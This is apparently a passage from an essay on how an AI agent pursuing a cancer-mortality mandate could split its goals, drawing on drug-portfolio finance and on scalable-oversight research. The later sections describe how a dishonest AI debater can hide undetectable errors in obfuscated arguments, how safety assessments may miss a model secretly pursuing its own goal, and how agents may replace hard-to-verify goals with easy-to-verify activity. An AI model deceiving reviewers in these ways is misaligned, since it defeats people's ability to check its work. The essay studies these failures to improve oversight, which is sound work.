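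Timing is another difficulty, because the three phases take about nine years in Chaudhuri and colleagues' model, so few drugs could have gone through all of them between 2012 and 2016. The 19% presumably combines results from different drugs at different stages, and the company must have chosen some of those drugs before it adopted the framework in 2011. The company's earlier results were also worse than the industry average, and a better run often follows an unusually bad one whatever management does.

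BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional drug types, and that the framework's real test will be unfamiliar biology. This matters for the cancer mandate because cancers without a good remedy are probably where the agent would most want help in choosing.

The framework still seems a sensible checklist. A project can fail on any one R even if everything else about it is right, and an agent can write a similar list for its own subgoals. For a screening programme, it might ask whether the test finds the disease early enough to matter, whether it reaches the women at risk, and whether the clinics can treat those who test positive.

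### The case for a portfolio

Most projects still fail even with better selection. Fernandez and colleagues proposed accepting the failures and putting a very large number of projects into a single fund, which they called a megafund.

They begin with a simplified example in which a drug costs $200 million to develop over ten years, has a 5% chance of success, and is worth $12.3 billion at the end if it succeeds. The expected return is 11.9% a year, but an investor in one such drug has a 95% chance of losing everything. If a fund instead spends $30 billion on 150 independent drugs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰, or 99.95%, and the chance of at least two is 99.6%. Two successes would bring in $24.6 billion, so the fund could borrow against the likely proceeds, which a company with a single drug could not do.

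For a more realistic test, they simulated a fund for cancer drugs, using the histories of 733 compounds that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2011. From these they estimated how likely a compound is to advance, stay in its current phase or fail in any six-month period. For example, a compound in phase 2 has about a 7% chance of advancing and an 8.5% chance of being withdrawn. The simulated fund buys compounds, pays for their trials and sells them when they reach a target stage or when it needs cash. The main cost and value assumptions are averages, in millions of dollars.

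| Stage | Price to acquire a compound | Cost of the stage | Value of a compound at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Phase 1 | 7.5 | 19 | 30 |
| Phase 2 | 20.1 | 50 | 82 |
| Phase 3 | 75.2 | 188 | 425 |

An approved drug is worth $1.87 billion on average. The team ran the simulation 500,000 times each for an early-stage fund and a late-stage fund.

| | Early-stage fund | Late-stage fund |
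|---|---|---|
| Capital | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Compounds at the start | 100 preclinical, 100 in phase 1 | 100 in phase 2 |
| Average result | 102 reach phase 2 | 7.6 approved, 21.3 more sold in phase 3 or under review |
| Shareholders' average return | 8.9% a year | 11.4% a year |
| Chance that shareholders lose money | 20% | 10% |
| Average return without borrowing | 7.2% a year | 7.2% a year |

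The funds repaid their bondholders in full in at least 99% of runs. These returns would not excite venture capitalists, but they might satisfy pension funds, which have far more money.

The simulation is less useful as a guide to choosing projects. *Frequently Asked Questions About Megafunds* (Fernandez, Lo and Stein, 2015) explains that the model picks compounds purely by their stage of development and leaves scientific advisers to decide which ones to terminate. An agent would have to make those decisions itself, and they are arguably the harder part of the job.

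The simulation also has a weakness that its inventors were partly aware of. It assumes a 20% correlation between the prices of any two compounds but treats their trials as independent, so one drug's failure doesn't make a similar drug any more likely to fail.

### When projects fail together

Correlation is the degree to which the parts of a plan tend to succeed or fail together. It can undo most of the benefit of having many projects.

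Suppose the agent funds ten drug projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose all ten drugs block the same protein. There is a 20% chance that blocking it helps patients, and if it does, each drug succeeds half the time. Each project still has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5), so an agent examining them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance of at least one success is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 20%, and adding more drugs against this protein could not raise it above 20%.

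The agent can do better by spreading the ten projects over several hypotheses, each with the same 20% chance of being true.

| Hypotheses | Projects on each | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 35% | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 56% | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 1 |

Even three projects on three separate hypotheses are more likely to produce at least one success (a 27% chance) than ten projects on a single hypothesis.

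Variance measures how widely a result is likely to stray from its average. If every project has variance σ², and any two projects have correlation ρ, then for *n* projects

variance of the average result = (σ² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

When ρ is 0, the variance is σ² ÷ *n*, which shrinks towards zero as the agent adds projects. When ρ is 1, the variance stays at σ² however many projects there are. In between, it never falls below ρσ², because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of projects. Ten projects have ten variances but 45 pairs, so the covariances between pairs soon outweigh the individual variances.

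The formula also shows how many independent projects a correlated portfolio is equivalent to, which is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ). In the example with one protein, ρ is 0.44, so by this measure the ten projects spread risk about as well as two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand projects are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah corrected the original model by allowing the trial outcomes themselves to be correlated. They simulated a smaller fund with $575 million and 23 preclinical drugs for rare diseases.

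| Correlation between trials | Shareholders' average return | Chance of a loss | Chance of more than 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% a year | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% a year | 19.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | 10.3% a year | 24.4% | 20.2% |

The average return hardly changes, but the chance of a loss more than doubles. The chance of a very good result triples, because projects that fail together also succeed together. Lo and Siah consider 0.2 a reasonable value for rare diseases, but it is a guess, because they searched for a historical estimate and found none.

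Chaudhuri and colleagues also had to guess the correlations, but they estimated one for each pair of projects. Their ovarian cancer portfolio has 25 projects, which make 300 pairs. Physicians and scientists rated how closely the projects in each pair were related, and the team converted the ratings into correlations between 10% and 90%. All 25 projects failed in 17% of the simulated runs. If the projects had been independent, all would have failed in about 3.4% of runs (0.874²⁵).

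An agent could do something similar without simulation by listing the assumptions behind each subgoal and marking those that appear more than once. It should include assumptions about itself. If one language model chose all ten drug targets after reading the same papers, a mistake in its reading could cause all ten to fail, even if the targets are biologically unrelated. The same problem arises in safety assessments when several pieces of evidence rest on one assumption.

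### BridgeBio

A company called BridgeBio has used the portfolio approach since 2015. Kumar, Lo and colleagues describe its history in *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation*. They include the company's founders and senior managers, so they are hardly neutral, but they are fairly frank about what went wrong.

BridgeBio develops drugs for genetic diseases, many of them rare. Its founders chose these diseases partly because each tends to have its own genetic cause, so the failure of one drug should not make the others much more likely to fail. Trials for rare diseases also need fewer patients, which makes it cheaper to run many.

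In December 2021 BridgeBio's most valuable drug, a heart treatment called acoramidis, failed a major test. After 12 months, patients who took it had not met the trial's target for how far they could walk in six minutes. The company's share price fell by 67%, then fell further in the following months. BridgeBio cut 30% of its workforce and paused some programmes.

On paper BridgeBio was well diversified, but investors had based most of its value on one drug. A count of projects can hide this. Suppose an agent puts 70% of its budget into one project and 2% into each of 15 others. Even if all 16 are independent, the risk is about the same as with two equal projects. (The equivalent number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, here 1 ÷ 0.496.)

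The portfolio did help the company survive, though. Lenders had provided more than $2 billion before the failure, partly because many separate programmes backed the loans. Good results from three other programmes unlocked another $300 million. The acoramidis trial's 30-month results, released in July 2023, were positive on deaths and heart-related hospital stays, and patients' walking had also improved by then.

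This complicates the advice about stopping rules. The walking test was a reasonable early measure, but a rule to stop at the first failed test would have ended work on a drug that worked. BridgeBio had planned both measurements from the start, so it was not just refusing to accept bad news when it continued. An agent that relies on an early measure should also decide in advance whether a bad result will end the project or only prompt a closer look.

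Kumar and colleagues consider Alzheimer's disease and immunotherapy poor candidates for portfolios because projects in those fields tend to depend on the same ideas. They also acknowledge that diseases that look unrelated may be linked in ways scientists haven't discovered. By 2024, no biotechnology company had issued the kind of bonds the original proposal relied on, which were to be publicly rated and backed by research, so BridgeBio is evidence for the portfolio but not for the whole megafund.

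### Weak projects

A fund that needs 150 projects may be tempted to accept any it can get. In *Cancer megafunds with in silico and in vitro validation* (2016), Yang, Debonneuil and colleagues studied what happens when many of the projects are "lemons", which have flaws that the seller knows about and the buyer does not. They suspect that drug research has plenty of lemons, since more than half of its published results may not be reproducible.

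In one of their examples, half of the 150 projects are lemons with no chance of success, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 5%, as in Fernandez and colleagues' simple example, so a buyer who knew only the average would not suspect that there were lemons. With this mix, shareholders earn 17.2% a year and have a 5% chance of getting back less than they put in. If the fund avoids all the lemons, they earn 27.1% a year and the chance of a loss is below 0.1%.

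Checking costs money too. Yang and colleagues assume that a fund that spends a share *v* of its budget on validation, such as repeating laboratory experiments, detects a lemon with probability 1 − e^(−10*v*). This assumed formula allows a rough calculation of how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can afford 100 projects and has plenty of candidates. Half of the candidates are lemons, and the rest each have a 10% chance of success.

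| Budget spent on checking | Lemons detected | Projects funded | Sound projects among them | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 63% | 90 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 86% | 80 | 70 | **7.0** |
| 30% | 95% | 70 | 67 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 99% | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |

With these numbers, the agent should spend about a fifth of its budget on checking. If it spends half, it catches nearly every lemon but achieves no more than it would without checking.

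Agents built on language models probably need this warning more than fund managers do. Such an agent can write a hundred plausible project proposals in an afternoon, and a list that long can easily look diversified when it isn't.

### Where the analogy holds for an agent

Whether the agent should think like a fund manager depends on how the results of its subgoals combine.

A portfolio approach works best when one success is enough, as in the search for a drug against a single tumour subtype. A second drug for the same patients adds much less than the first, so the agent should give a lot of weight to raising the chance of at least one success from 20% to 65%.

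The case for spreading risk is weaker when the benefits of separate successes add together. Suppose ten projects each target a different cancer, and each has a 10% chance of averting 10,000 deaths. Together they avert 10,000 deaths on average, whether they are independent or share a hypothesis. An investor would prefer independent projects because they are less risky as a group, but a foundation that counts every death equally has no obvious reason to prefer them.

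There may also be less obvious reasons to diversify. BridgeBio needed to survive its bad year to benefit from the good ones, and a foundation's board might likewise close a programme that had nothing to show after five years. Returns may also diminish if ten treatments succeeding at once would overwhelm the clinics that have to deliver them. These are good reasons to diversify, but the agent should check that they apply before it gives up any expected benefit to reduce risk.

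The analogy fails when every part is needed, and some of its advice is then the opposite of what the agent should do. The colorectal screening programme described earlier works only 51% of the time if each of its three steps independently works 80% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, perhaps because one well-run hospital does all three, the programme works 80% of the time. Because correlation helps here, an agent that spread the steps over three unrelated contractors to diversify its risk would make the programme less reliable.

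A fund can drop its weakest project and carry on with the others, but a screening programme averts no deaths without its weakest step. The agent has to repair that step, replace it or stop the whole programme.

In the cancer mandate, the agent can treat its separate programmes, and the candidates within each drug search, rather like a portfolio. Within a screening programme, it should work more like an engineer and look for the part most likely to fail.

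A drug fund can sell a half-developed drug, and in Lo and Siah's model such sales bring in most of the cash. An agent has no buyer for a half-finished screening programme, so it loses more when it stops one and should be more careful about what it starts.

The agent can also learn as it goes. Lo and Siah found that a fund earned less if it bought its projects over two years instead of all at once (9.2% to 9.9% a year, compared with 11.0%). But this was because the later projects had less time before the fund closed, and the simulation didn't account for managers using the extra time to choose better ones. If the agent can learn from the first district's screening programme how to run the next ten, it should probably not start all eleven at once.

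### What a financial measure leaves out

A fund needs a common measure to compare its projects, and it uses money. An agent that copied the fund's method and also used money as its measure could neglect patients the foundation cares about.

For example, Chaudhuri and colleagues' private fund of 25 early-stage ovarian cancer projects earned an average of 8.5% a year, but it had a 31.4% chance of losing money and lost an average of 80% of its capital in the worst quarter of cases. They concluded that private investors would probably stay away. An agent that ranked cancers by financial return would put ovarian cancer near the bottom, although it kills about 152,000 women a year worldwide.

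Public money has not filled the gap. The one-nineteenth figure mentioned earlier refers to funding from the US National Cancer Institute, which came to $97,000 per year of life lost per 100 new cases of ovarian cancer. The equivalent for breast or prostate cancer would be about $1.8 million. The institute doesn't invest for profit, so profit can't be the only reason ovarian cancer is neglected. An agent that divided its effort by past public spending instead of financial return would still neglect women with ovarian cancer.

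BridgeBio says it aims to maximise the years of healthy life that its drugs add, but each programme must also be worth more than it costs. When the share price collapsed and capital became more expensive, some programmes no longer met that condition, and BridgeBio paused them. This financial measure changed the company's priorities even though the diseases were as serious as before and the acoramidis result had not made the other drugs any less likely to work.

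The foundation's agent should therefore rank its options by deaths averted and treat its budget as a limit. Any ranking by expected results will put cancers with no good remedy last, so if the foundation wants them to get something, the agent should set aside a minimum share for them before ranking the rest.

The agent could also try to make a neglected part more attractive to others. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested two ways to do this for a fund that mixed phase 1 and phase 2 projects. Grants of $10 million for each phase 1 project barely reduced the average loss in the worst quarter of cases, from 65.8% to 64.0%. A government guarantee covering the first $1 billion of losses reduced that average loss to 35.1%, at an expected cost of $237 million. A foundation with enough capital could offer such a guarantee itself, and investors' money would then pay for much of the research.

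## Splitting work so that people can check it

A drug company can use the result of a clinical trial to decide whether to continue a project, but much of what the foundation's agent produces will come with no such result. Suppose the agent delivers a 400-page plan for spending the money. Nobody at the foundation knows enough about tobacco taxes, laboratories and tumour genetics to judge the whole plan, and it could take decades to see whether deaths fall. But an economist could check the tax estimates, and a nurse could check whether a clinic can treat forty women a week.

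Many proposals for overseeing AI start from the observation that a person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. They address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on work that is too long or too specialised for people to evaluate directly.

To check a claim in parts, a reviewer needs a decomposition, which consists of several subclaims and the further claim that together they imply the original. For example, the agent might report that a screening programme has prevented 28 deaths from cervical cancer (an invented figure).

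| Part of the claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 women returned a test kit | Anyone with the delivery records |
| The laboratory found precancerous lesions in 300 of them | A technician who retests some of the samples |
| Doctors treated 280 of these women | Anyone with the clinics' records |
| One in ten of the treated lesions would have become a fatal cancer, so the programme prevented 28 deaths | An epidemiologist, with some uncertainty |

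The last row links the records to the conclusion. If only one lesion in fifty would have been fatal, the programme prevented about six deaths, even though every record is correct. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes this problem in experiments where people argued for right and wrong answers in front of a judge. Someone defending a wrong answer could give a misleading impression using only true statements. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the opponent challenge the link between the statements and the conclusion, as well as the statements themselves.

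*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes the factored cognition hypothesis, the hope that any question can be split into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. The subquestions would be split in turn, until a smart person could answer each of the smallest ones in perhaps 15 minutes.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used this idea to train AI models. They were concerned with tasks such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where human judgement may be poor and the real outcome takes ten years to appear. Training a model on something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, could teach it to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Their alternative, iterated amplification, repeats these steps:

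1. A person takes a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person uses those answers to answer the original question.
4. The model trains on the result, so that it learns to give the same answer directly.
5. The person returns to step 1 with the improved model and can now tackle slightly harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it for the easy parts of harder questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data.

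The team tested the method on five computational puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find the item's position after 20 repetitions, the model can find its position after 10 and then move it another 10. The models learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained on the correct answers. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the answers, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

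However, a short program, not a person, split the tasks in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

The puzzles also left no room for disagreement about how to combine the answers. But in the transit example, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs now against costs later, and in the cancer mandate, someone has to decide how much a death in 2060 counts. Christiano and colleagues say the objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the model. So if the foundation lets the agent combine the answers, the agent will make some of the foundation's value judgements.

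The finished model also answers without the subquestions, so a reviewer who sees only its final answer has no parts to check. The model may also have learned a quite different way of solving the problem.

### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in parts. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a single summary of the book.

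People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two summaries. For each step, they needed to read only a passage or a set of shorter summaries. Reading each book in full would have made every piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

The model wrote summaries as good as people's for about 5% of the books. Its other summaries were usually sensible but often left out important details or missed the wider context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary begins with his schooldays in Hawaii and his mother, while the model's best begins with his election as president.

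The way the team trained the model may explain some of the omissions. They rewarded each summary separately, without considering its effect on the summary of the whole book. A detail that looks trivial in chapter 2 may matter in chapter 30, but a person judging the summary of chapter 2 can't know that. The robot that left by the nearest exit had the same weakness. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages as context, but these contained nothing about what came later.

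The tree of summaries often lets a reader easily check a fact in a summary by tracing it back to the passage it came from, but it gives the reader no starting point for finding what the summary omitted.

GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so the team had to split the books anyway. Models can now read a whole book at once, so splitting is mainly useful for checking their work.

Books were also an easy case because every step was the same kind of task and needed the same skill. By the tests in the first section, a long novel is one large problem rather than a bundle. Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

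### Delegating only what someone can verify

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for delegation that they call contract-first decomposition. Before an agent hands over a task, it has to establish how someone will verify the result. If the result would be too subjective or complex to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the agent splits the task again. It keeps splitting until every piece can be verified by an available method, such as a mathematical proof or an automatic test of a program.

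The rule works well for software, where such checks are common. It also makes the agent decide what counts as success before starting work, much as a target product profile does for a drug company.

With the cancer mandate, though, repeated splitting can change what the agent is trying to do.

| Subgoal | What someone could verify within a year | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Screen women for cervical cancer | Kits returned and lesions treated | How many of the lesions would have killed |
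| Help smokers to quit | Breath tests six months later | Whether they start again |
| Win a higher tobacco tax | Reports written and meetings held | Whether any of it changed a vote |
| Find a new way to treat pancreatic cancer | Experiments completed | Whether they were the right experiments |

The screening contract is still close to what the foundation wants, but the contracts in the last two rows mostly describe activity. An agent could fulfil all of them without getting the tax raised or coming any closer to a treatment.

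An agent that follows the rule strictly may also favour subgoals that are easy to verify, or drop the others altogether. It could then miss much of the possible benefit. In the US figures from the first section, tobacco control accounts for about 3.4 million of the 5.94 million deaths averted, although its effect on deaths took decades to appear.

Tomašev and colleagues note that open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight, and they want some parts marked for people to do. They don't say that hard-to-verify work should be abandoned, and the foundation could help prevent that by requiring the agent to list every subgoal that failed the verification test and what happened to it. If the list shows that the agent replaced "win a higher tobacco tax" with twelve meetings, the foundation can object.

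The contracts also don't cover whether completing the parts will achieve the overall goal. A contract can require a laboratory to test 10,000 kits, but no contractor promises that fewer women will die as a result.

### Flaws that nobody can find

When an argument has too many parts for people to check them all, someone has to choose which ones to check. In AI debate, one AI system defends an answer and another chooses the step it considers weakest. The first system then breaks that step into smaller ones, and the two systems repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

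*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program. The reviewing system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single line, then to the library that line uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

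However, the reviewing system has to be able to locate errors. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A standard test proves quickly that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has none, and support this with two subclaims:

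- it has no prime factor below some number X
- it has no prime factor above X

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the debate moves to either half of the range, the dishonest debater can split that half in the same way. Almost every range they examine really will contain no factor.

People managed something similar with physics questions. They picked a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong, argued for it, and repeated the process. After many rounds, they either were defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

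Random checks are of little help. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it.

Honest arguments can look as bad as dishonest ones. One honest argument about physics had about 30 steps, and less than half of it was written out. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion (0.99³⁰). The honest and dishonest debaters both say that every step is probably right, so the judge can't tell which one is honest.

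The foundation could face the same problem. Suppose the agent claims that a plan with 200 steps will prevent 10,000 deaths a year in a region where only 8,000 people a year die of cancer. The foundation would know that something is wrong, but it couldn't tell from the total which step to correct. If the claim were less absurd, the foundation wouldn't know there was an error.

Barnes and Christiano think the problem may limit iterated amplification as well as debate. They also believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short or robust enough for these methods to verify.

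### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary debate, the honest side loses if it can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that lets it express uncertainty instead:

1. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
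4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process.
5. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining small claim is true.

Alice and Bob are both AI systems. Alice gains points when she correctly identifies the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities and loses points when she gets it wrong. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice can't beat him, because she doesn't know which of his probabilities to raise or lower.

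An honest Alice wins only if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the 2026 version, an argument is stable with a factor of ρ if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance, however the errors are correlated. For an argument that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, and the same 1% limit per step means the chance of a wrong conclusion could reach 10%.

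A high ρ makes training difficult. On a scale from −1 to 1, the honest prover's guaranteed score is 1 ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Scores this small would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

The number of subclaims at each split matters too, because Bob's computation grows in proportion to 2^(3*q) for *q* subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. To defend its plan for a hundred cancers this way, an agent would have to group them into a tree with only a few branches at each split.

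An early version of the main theorem behind the guarantee contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it after joining the project.

The protocol also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of the same model. In the discussion of the 2025 article, Irving accepted that a stronger Alice might be able to make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

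The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. This protects the judge against deception, but it also means rejecting some good arguments.

Beth Barnes's objection rests on that drawback. Replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, she praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could already avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the new protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started with.

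Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute questioned this, suggesting that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. Irving said he agreed with Barnes. Irving and Brown-Cohen had left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

Barnes's objection seems right for the cancer mandate. The case for a screening programme fails if any one of its steps fails. An honest agent can't always recast such a case as independent pieces of evidence, where the conclusion needs only most of them to hold.

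### Evidence that shares an assumption

Irving and Pfau also contributed to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a wider critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents research how to make the next generation of AI safe. The agents' results feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. It argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

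Splitting the assessment into parts leaves two problems. One is that some of the parts still require difficult judgement, even when each is a short question. For example, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another, and experts may disagree. The foundation would have the same trouble deciding how far the results of a trial among Canadian men apply to women in a rural district elsewhere.

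The other problem is combining the results. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the new system is safe. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, they all fail together, like ten drugs that block the same protein. A reviewer could check every paper, find each one sound, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

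Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't handle this well. Debate, for instance, treats a claim as the conclusion of a logical argument, but each paper gives only a probability, and these probabilities depend on one another in complicated ways.

Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique. Someone who compares every pair of papers may still miss others. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third notes whether the results match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The agents may also have been trained on the same data, and the reviewers may have the same biases.

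A few key papers would be easier to combine, but the result would then depend on whether the agent chose the right ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other fields. For example, engineers who assess the safety of complex systems can draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions.

This problem also affects the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate needs. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that such arguments exist when a claim has enough independent evidence, but they asked whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent.

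The foundation has one advantage over the safety researchers, which is that it can eventually count deaths and correct its mistakes, at least for programmes that work quickly. Bowkis and colleagues worry partly because a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the error.

### Do people judge parts better than wholes?

Splitting can still help. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it does as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Christiano and colleagues' training method required even less, since the person and the copies of the model only had to do slightly better together than one copy alone. Experiments on whether people do judge the parts better have had mixed results so far.

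Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divided the checking by specialty. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't heart disease. For multiple-choice questions with *K* options, a randomly chosen specialist confirms or rules out the option in their own field. From the questions where the specialist ruled an option out, it is possible to estimate how often an AI system is right:

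estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1) × share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the correct answer, so at that accuracy an evaluator needs almost four times as many of these judgements for an equally precise estimate. Yin and colleagues tested the approach on medical and financial benchmarks as a proof of concept.

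The method gives an average over many questions, so it can't show whether any particular answer is right. It also needs exactly one correct option per question, which suits a diagnosis but not a bundled goal, where a lung specialist and a breast specialist may both contribute.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of about nine subtasks each. It answered the subtasks it was confident about, left the rest to people recruited online, and then combined all the answers. The effect on accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks.

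| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Understanding a long text (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Finding facts on the web (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three benchmarks) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

These numbers are rough because the team used only 191 questions for this part of the study, all ones the model was unsure about, so most rows are based on about 30 questions or fewer. The biggest gain, on QuALITY, probably isn't evidence that people checked the parts well, because the model passed just 0.5% of the subtasks to people. Most of the improvement must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the model's own work on the subtasks.

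A larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues), found a more worrying pattern. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. Some people worked alone. For others, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could change. Each percentage is for the most common answer among three people, and the figures in the middle row are calculated from others in the paper.

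| Questions | People working alone | People given subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Gemini got right by itself | about 78% | about 89% |
| Those Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | **21.8%** |

People became slightly more accurate overall, but much worse at catching the model's mistakes. They were right where Gemini was wrong on about 13% of the questions when working alone, but on only about 8% with the subtasks. For oversight, this loss outweighs the gain, because the person is there to catch the model's mistakes. People's accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

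The filled-in answers are a likely cause. On one benchmark, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly reviewing finished work. The study can't separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of seeing the answers, and Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't prove cause and effect.

In their smaller study, Xu and colleagues did not find this imbalance when people answered the doubtful subtasks without seeing the model's answers. They did find it when people saw the model's two best guesses at the whole answer. Seeing these guesses improved accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

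The foundation could therefore give its reviewers the evidence for each part of the plan but hide the agent's conclusion until they have written their own. Shi and colleagues propose testing both measures. Reviewing a plan this way would take longer, but a review adds nothing if the reviewer simply agrees with the agent.

### Correct answers to the wrong subquestions

In the deception benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini split the conversations by topic, so a conversation about gardening produced subtasks about gardening advice. None of the subtasks was about whether the AI was being deceptive, so even a reviewer who answered all of them perfectly could have learned nothing about its deceptiveness.

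Checking the answers to subquestions is different from checking whether the subquestions were the right ones, and the same is true of subgoals. A reviewer might confirm that the agent's plans for breast cancer and colorectal cancer are both excellent and that both budgets add up. If the overall plan does nothing about smoking, these checks won't reveal it.

A reviewer can grade the split separately from the result. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges research agents, which may hand parts of their work to subagents. The subtasks have to be concrete, useful and non-overlapping, and the judge must fail an agent for pointless delegation even if its final answer is correct. An agent gets no credit for rewording its own task and passing it on. These criteria would catch an agent that gave a subagent the goal "lower cancer mortality", but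 subtasks can meet all of them and still omit an important part of that goal, such as lung cancer.

An expert can catch such omissions by writing a short list of the main ways to prevent cancer deaths before seeing the agent's list, and then comparing the two.

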